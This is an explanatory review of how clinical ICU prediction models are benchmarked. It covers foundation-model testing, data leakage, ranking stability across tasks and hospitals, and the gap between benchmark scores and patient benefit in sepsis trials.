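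The most useful test so far took place at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a German hospital whose records are not public. In a talk abstract published by CAIM (2026), a centre for AI in medicine in Vienna, Moritz Fuchs measures ICareFM's value in "local patient equivalence", the number of labelled local patients that a hospital's own model needs to match it. Fuchs reports that ICareFM, once adapted to the hospital, beat local models trained on over 60,000 stays.

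If that holds up, it is a much stronger result than anything above, because 60,000 stays is about six times the number at which Burger and colleagues' earlier GRU lost its advantage over LightGBM. But the measure depends on the local model, since a poorly tuned one needs more patients to catch up and so makes ICareFM look more valuable. The abstract doesn't report scores, name the local models or describe how they were tuned. Fuchs is also an ICareFM author, so although the test data were separate from the training data, the team was not independent.

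In *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, the clinicians Moffett and Weissman accept that a foundation model could improve performance across hospitals, but argue that it wouldn't remove the main obstacles to using such models at the bedside.

### Whether the public databases can still serve as test sets

ICareFM was trained on an enlarged version of the 2024 collection, which already included every ICU database freely available to academics. The PhysioNet download that Burger and colleagues are preparing will make pretraining much easier for other teams but leave fewer databases for testing the resulting models.

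If the pretraining data included the test patients, the test is compromised even if pretraining used no outcome labels. A model that learned to forecast a patient's next measurements, or the time of the next event, has trained on what happened to that patient. If the data included only other patients from the same hospital, the test is still a valid internal test, but it no longer shows how well the model performs at a new hospital.

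Burger and colleagues' 2024 results give a rough idea of how much that second case matters. They trained a GRU once on all the databases together and once with the target left out, then scored both versions on the target's test patients. Over the 20 cases in the table above, the version trained on other patients from the target hospital scored 2.4 points higher on average. For kidney failure on eICU, the difference was 4.6 points. The GRU was trained with labels, and the advantage may be smaller for pretraining without them. An average difference of 2.4 points is larger than the gain reported for most new models over old ones.

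Developers can avoid the problem by pretraining again for each test, with the target database left out. Jagd and colleagues did this, and pretraining each of their three versions took three to seven hours on a single graphics processor. Repeating it for a model on ICareFM's scale takes far more computation, but the claim that a foundation model works at new hospitals depends on leaving the test database out. MIMIC needs special care because its releases overlap. Jagd and colleagues used a subset of MIMIC-III that ends in 2008 and leaves out anyone who reappears in MIMIC-IV. Pike kept only MIMIC-IV stays from 2013 onwards, so no stay appears in both the training and the test data, but a returning patient still could.

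It would also help if developers published the identifiers of every stay used in pretraining. Later teams could then remove those stays from their test sets, or at least report how many remain. Teams that download a pretrained model now often have to guess which stays it was trained on.

The larger Amsterdam edition, with admissions up to 2023, will contain stays that no earlier model has trained on. But a model pretrained on the older edition has already trained on data from that hospital, so the new stays cannot show how well it works at an unfamiliar one. The stays in MIMIC-IV's private test set were still public in version 2.0, which YAIB's published cohorts use, so any model pretrained on those cohorts may already have trained on some of them. Hospitals that have never released their records, like the one in Germany, now offer the cleanest test, but outside researchers cannot repeat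 it.

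## What a leaderboard position says about progress and clinical use

The usual argument for shared benchmarks comes from computer vision. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009, and a yearly competition on it began in 2010. Over the next ten years, the share of images whose correct label was among a model's five best guesses rose from 73.8% to 98.7%. Researchers hoped a benchmark on hospital records would have a similar effect.

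### Three years of the MIMIC-III benchmark

Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020), in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, checked whether machine learning on these data had progressed. They went through 1,127 publications looking for benchmarks on tabular medical data, and found that only the MIMIC-III benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues had enough comparable follow-up work to measure progress. Other papers had cited the rival benchmark by Purushotham and colleagues about 80 times, but it comes in so many versions that few of those papers had solved the same problem.

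About 190 papers had cited the MIMIC-III benchmark since its preprint appeared in 2017, and only 19 of them had trained models on exactly the same set-up. Many of the others had changed the preprocessing, the split, the task definition or the patients. The 19 papers proposed attention networks, capsule networks, Bayesian neural networks, transfer learning and more. Thirteen of them predicted death in hospital, nine did phenotyping, five decompensation and three length of stay. Together with the original paper and all the baselines, this gave 210 models. (The paper's introduction gives 178.)

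For each task, Bellamy and colleagues plotted the best score in each paper against its date and fitted a straight line. None of the four slopes differed significantly from zero.

This rules out anything like the ImageNet curve but not a slow gain of a point or two, because a line through three to thirteen data points detects only large changes. The benchmark's fixed test set has roughly 3,200 stays and 420 deaths for the mortality task, so each AUROC is uncertain by a little over one point on a 100-point scale. Some of the 19 papers also describe models designed to be easier to interpret, or to report their own uncertainty, at the same accuracy rather than to raise the score.

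Bellamy and colleagues also averaged the scores that different papers had reported for the most common models. SAnD is an attention network from 2017.

| Task and metric | Logistic regression | LSTM | GRU | SAnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, AUROC | 83.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Decompensation, AUROC | 87.0 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| Phenotyping, average AUROC | 73.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
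| Length of stay, kappa | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.415 |

The recurrent networks beat logistic regression by about three points on phenotyping and decompensation. Their lead of 1.3 to 1.6 points on death in hospital was not statistically significant. Bellamy and colleagues found no significant lead on length of stay either, though the LSTM led by about three standard errors there, based on very few results. In their introduction, they write that deep learning does no better than traditional methods "in most cases", which is a little harsh, since every network in the table scores at least as well as logistic regression on every task.

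The logistic regression scores for predicting death also varied between papers, with a standard error of 1.3 points, even though all the papers used the same patients. Logistic regression gives nearly the same answer when refitted to the same inputs, so most of that spread must come from differences in features and settings. The spread is about as large as the networks' supposed lead.

Bellamy and colleagues suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the flat trend. Whether a patient dies in hospital depends partly on decisions by doctors and families, which the measurements don't include. In medical imaging, researchers can compare a model with trained doctors to see how much the model could still improve. Nobody has such a reference for predicting death, so a plateau could mean that the models are poor or that they already extract nearly all the predictive information in the data.

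Later work fits the second reading for death but contradicts it for other outcomes. Six years on, the best scores that Nie and colleagues compared for the same mortality task were less than a point above the LSTM average in the table. But on YAIB's hourly kidney injury task in MIMIC-IV, the GRU led logistic regression by more than 13 points. The 2020 result is best read as a finding about four tasks with 17 variables, and it doesn't show that better models are useless on ICU data.

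### Whether rankings carry over to other tasks

A hospital usually wants to predict something that isn't on the leaderboard. Many commentators have therefore argued that benchmark tasks need to be clinically meaningful, and that the work of defining them holds the field back. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) tested whether tasks need to be meaningful by comparing model rankings on carefully designed tasks with rankings on tasks that have almost no clinical meaning.

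They rebuilt 12 algorithms from the past decade in one framework. AI coding agents wrote the implementations, one agent for each algorithm and the same tests for all, so that no model got more attention than the others. They trained each algorithm from scratch on MIMIC-IV and on NWICU, a smaller database from Northwestern's ICUs. For each database they used ten clinical tasks, such as predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours or readmission within 30 days. They also had a program generate ten random tasks by picking an event code and a time horizon from the records. One random task is to predict whether staff will remove a catheter of a particular gauge within two days, and another is to predict whether the patient will have a portable chest X-ray within two years.

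Pollet and McDermott compared 12 algorithms, which form 66 pairs, in four settings (random and clinical tasks on each of two databases). For every two settings, they counted how often the same algorithm in a pair had the higher average AUROC in both. Agreement ranged from 76% to 92%, where chance would give 50%, and was 91% between the random and clinical tasks on MIMIC-IV. They conclude that researchers can do a first comparison of methods on random tasks, which need no clinical expertise.

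The result supports the use of benchmarks, but the agreement figure somewhat overstates the case for them. The same three models come last in all four settings, which guarantees agreement on 27 of the 66 pairs, and researchers rarely need help choosing between a strong model and one that barely beats guessing. In the published scores for NWICU, 15 of the 36 pairs among the nine stronger models swap places between the random and the clinical tasks, so agreement there is not much better than chance. The table shows the ranks of five of the nine.

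| Model | MIMIC-IV, random | MIMIC-IV, clinical | NWICU, random | NWICU, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large (boosted trees, millions of features) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR (pretrained transformer) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned (pretrained transformer) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| RETAIN (recurrent network, 2016) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| ICU-XGBoost (boosted trees, few features) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

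The same model comes first everywhere, so a leaderboard would have pointed a hospital to the right model, but it would have been a poor guide to the middle places. ICU-XGBoost, the tree model from Johnson, Pollard and Mark's 2017 study, does much better on clinical tasks than on random ones, probably because its short list of vital signs and laboratory tests suits outcomes like kidney injury. RETAIN does the opposite. The order of the nine models changes less between hospitals if the tasks stay clinical, with 7 of the 36 pairs swapping places.

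Rankings on individual tasks also differ from the average ranking. On the clinical tasks, 15% to 17% of the pairwise comparisons went against the overall order, compared with 8% to 11% on the random tasks. Pollet and McDermott take this as early evidence that properties of a task favour particular designs. Some of the difference may be noise, though, because the clinical tasks have fewer cases. The test set for circulatory failure in MIMIC-IV contains 45 positive examples, and by the paper's rule of thumb, an AUROC based on so few could be off by seven or eight points.

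For six clinical tasks that exist in both databases, the models' order was more similar between the same task in two hospitals (a rank correlation of 0.60) than between mismatched pairs of those tasks (0.44). However, the correlation for all mismatched pairs was 0.55, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.55 could be due to chance.

Their third question, which Bellamy and colleagues had also raised, was whether newer algorithms are better. Averaged over the 40 tasks, the best model was MEDS-Tab-large, which uses gradient boosting, a method older than any of the published models. On MIMIC-IV, it uses about six million features, which summarise every code in the database over many time windows. It reaches an average AUROC of 86.9, compared with 80.4 for the same kind of trees with ICU-XGBoost's few features. At least in this comparison, the decade's progress came from giving an old method much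 more of the record. However, MEDS-Tab-large took about 28 hours per random task on MIMIC-IV, while the second-best model overall took two.

Pollet and McDermott propose evaluating new methods in two stages. Researchers would first estimate the part of a model's performance that is stable across settings, using many tasks that are easy to run on several databases. They would then look for tasks where the model departs from its usual rank and try to explain why. In one example that partly worked, the paper compares MEDS-EIC-AR, which learns to predict the next event, with MOTOR, which learns to predict the time until each of many events. MOTOR should therefore gain on MEDS-EIC-AR at longer horizons. It clearly did on NWICU. On MIMIC-IV the trend was in the same direction but not significant.

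The study uses only two databases, reports only AUROC, and doesn't repeat training with different random seeds. The agents rebuilt the models without input from the original developers. Burger and colleagues found that the best source of training data differed between hospitals, which is a reason to test on more than two databases before relying on the 76% to 92% range.

### Comparing methods without moving the data

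More databases are hard to get because most hospitals can't release their records. Xu and colleagues argue that benchmarks have to work on private data, since otherwise nobody will learn which methods do well on the kind of data hospitals hold. The MEDS-DEV project attempts this by storing shared task definitions, instructions for training each model, and results, while leaving patient data where they are.

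A hospital that wants to take part goes through four steps:

1. Convert its records to the MEDS event format.
2. Extract the task from its ACES file, after filling in the local codes.
3. Train the listed models on its own patients and make predictions for its test set.
4. Run the shared evaluation script and send back the scores, without any patient data.

The main metric is AUROC. Data conversion, the first step, is getting easier. The slide deck *MEDS & OHDSI* (McDermott, May 2026) lists ready-made converters for MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID, the Amsterdam and Salzburg databases and NWICU, as well as for the general hospital formats OMOP and FHIR.

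In MEDS-DEV, hospitals share the recipe for training a model, and each site trains its own copy. A hospital can therefore use the benchmark to choose which method to train on its own records, but not to find out whether a model trained in Boston would work in Bern, as the project's documentation acknowledges. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*, an article about the MEDS format, presents local training as an advantage because it keeps the data in the hospital.

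With this decentralised design, outsiders can't check a score from a private database, so a mistake in one hospital's local codes could go unnoticed. Including a few public databases would partly solve this, because anyone could rerun those results. The system currently supports only yes-or-no outcomes, which excludes predicting creatinine values or length of stay, and its ACES task files don't suit complex labels such as sepsis. Smaller hospitals may also lack the computing power to run some recipes.

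### Reusing the same test patients

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance if the model was chosen without it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that if researchers instead evaluate many models on the test set and keep the best, the winner's score is too high. The winner was chosen partly because it happened to suit the particular patients in the test set.

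The size of the effect depends on how many models are compared and how noisy their scores are. Suppose that all 210 models in Bellamy and colleagues' review were equally good at predicting death. Each AUROC has an error of about 1.2 points, but the models share most of it because they are tested on the same patients. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, about 0.4 points are specific to each model. The highest of the 210 scores would then be about one point above the average by chance alone, which is the size of many published improvements.

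*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers take ideas from published papers, whose authors presumably reported the best of many models they had tried on the test set. Information about the test patients can therefore spread through the literature without anyone cheating, even if each team uses them only once.

The measurements are more reassuring than the argument, though they come from outside medicine. Researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to a change in the images and little to overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the ImageNet models kept almost the same order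 on the new images. On Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, the public leaderboard was also a good guide to the ranking on hidden data, even though thousands of teams had been submitting to it.

ICU benchmarks may be easier to overfit through test-set reuse than other benchmarks, for two reasons. Most ICU tasks have only two possible answers, and *The Benchmark Lottery* notes that having many makes a test set harder to overfit. ICU test sets also contain few cases, often only a few hundred deaths, so chance has a larger effect on scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* also observes that earlier studies had not isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test data. Test-set reuse probably hasn't changed the order of ICU models whose scores differ widely, but its effect on models with similar scores appears to be unknown.

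### Depending on one hospital in Boston

Clinical research on open ICU databases relies heavily on MIMIC. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 clinical papers based on these databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, 197 MIMIC-IV, 107 the older MIMIC-II, 196 eICU and six the Amsterdam database. None used HiRID, probably because the review covered only papers with a clinical aim. Most of the papers (1,186) used only one database.

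A smaller review, *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, found that 21 of 36 studies had developed their models on a version of MIMIC, and only 4 had validated them externally. Van de Water and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using MIMIC because new papers need to compare their results with those of older papers, which used MIMIC-III.

Whether this has led researchers to the wrong models is a separate question, and the best test of it so far is the 2019 PhysioNet challenge on early sepsis prediction. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, released training data from two hospital systems, one of them the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data, and kept a third system entirely hidden. In the official phase, each team could have ten entries scored, on hidden Boston patients only. The organisers then ran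 the final entries once on the full test data. They disqualified groups that had entered under several names, which would have given them extra attempts.

Entries from 88 teams were scored on all three systems, so the organisers could check whether the ranking in one hospital matched that in another. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A is Boston, B is Emory University Hospital, and C is the hidden system. The utility score rewards alarms in the hours before sepsis and penalises false ones.

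| Hospital systems compared | Ranking by AUROC | Ranking by utility score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both with training data | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The AUROC ranking in Boston was an excellent guide to the AUROC ranking in hospital C, which no team had data from. For the utility score, the Boston ranking was no guide at all. This is probably because AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, while the utility score depends on when the model raises an alarm. Teams set their thresholds on data from A and B, and a threshold that worked well there could easily have produced far too many alarms, or hardly any, in C. Reyna and colleagues also blame models that had learned one hospital's habits of collecting data.

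The overfitting would then be real but partly fixable, since a hospital can reset a threshold with a modest amount of its own data. The high AUROC correlations cover entries ranging from very good to very bad, and such a wide spread in quality makes any two rankings look more alike. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020) reports that, in the same challenge, groups that did well on the public databases tended to do poorly on the hidden one. This is true of the utility score but not of AUROC.

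### From a good score to a patient who benefits

In a January 2026 viewpoint, Moffett and Weissman note that researchers have published hundreds of machine learning models meant to support decisions in critical care. They add that hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and that even fewer of the models have gone through a rigorous clinical trial. Moffett and Weissman's doubts about foundation models start from this record.

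A model can perform much worse in a hospital than its developer reports, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, which Epic supplied with its record system, and the company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so it rarely gave staff new information.

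Different sepsis definitions may explain part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76, since they can move an AUROC by that much. The case is also dated, and the Epic model that Dutta and colleagues evaluated in 2026 scored higher. But an external test revealed the first model's problem years after hospitals had started using it.

Even an accurate alert helps only if someone sees it and acts on it sooner than they otherwise would have, and the earlier treatment works. A retrospective dataset can't test any of these steps, because the patients in it have already been treated. Testing them requires a study in which the alert is used for some patients and not others. A few such studies exist for sepsis.

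Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial with 142 patients in two San Francisco ICUs. In the group with machine learning alerts, 6 of 67 patients died in hospital, against 16 of 75 in the group with the hospital's existing sepsis detector. The average stay was 10.3 days with the alerts and 13.0 days without them. The effect looks large, but the trial was so small that two more deaths in the alert group would have left the difference in mortality well within the range of chance. Some of the authors worked for the company that made the algorithm.

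Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a deep learning model. After the introduction, deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points and staff followed the recommended treatment steps more often. However, a before-and-after study can't separate the model's effect from anything else that changed at the same time, and the study period included the pandemic.

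The strongest evidence of clinical benefit comes from a system that would do badly on any leaderboard. In a trial of about 60,000 patients, Arabi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia switched on an electronic sepsis alert. The alert used qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. These were ordinary wards, where nurses check patients much less often than in an ICU, so the same alert might achieve little in intensive care. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that saving more patients depends on gaining another point of AUROC.

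None of these studies compares two models from a benchmark, so there's no direct evidence on whether the higher-ranked one would help patients more. That evidence would be very hard to collect, because a trial would need about 19,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 14%. No hospital could run such a trial for every new network, or even for the six models in YAIB's main comparison.

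The best defence of benchmarks is that they let a research group compare a dozen methods in days, using existing records and without putting any patient at risk. They have also helped expose weak baselines, as boosted trees have performed strongly in one comparison after another. Putting a neural network through a trial would be wasteful if a tree model with simple features predicts as well. Bellamy and colleagues have doubts about progress, but they still call good predictive performance a necessary criterion for a clinical model.

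Benchmark builders mostly don't claim more than this. Van de Water and colleagues ask YAIB users to consider carefully the compromises made in harmonising the databases, and they "strongly recommend clinical validation" before anyone uses the models to make practical decisions. They also note that they compared the models only on common machine learning metrics and left fairness between patient groups for later work. McDermott, who works on both MEDS and the two-stage proposal, told the MIT Jameel Clinic that these tools will take a long time to improve patient care.
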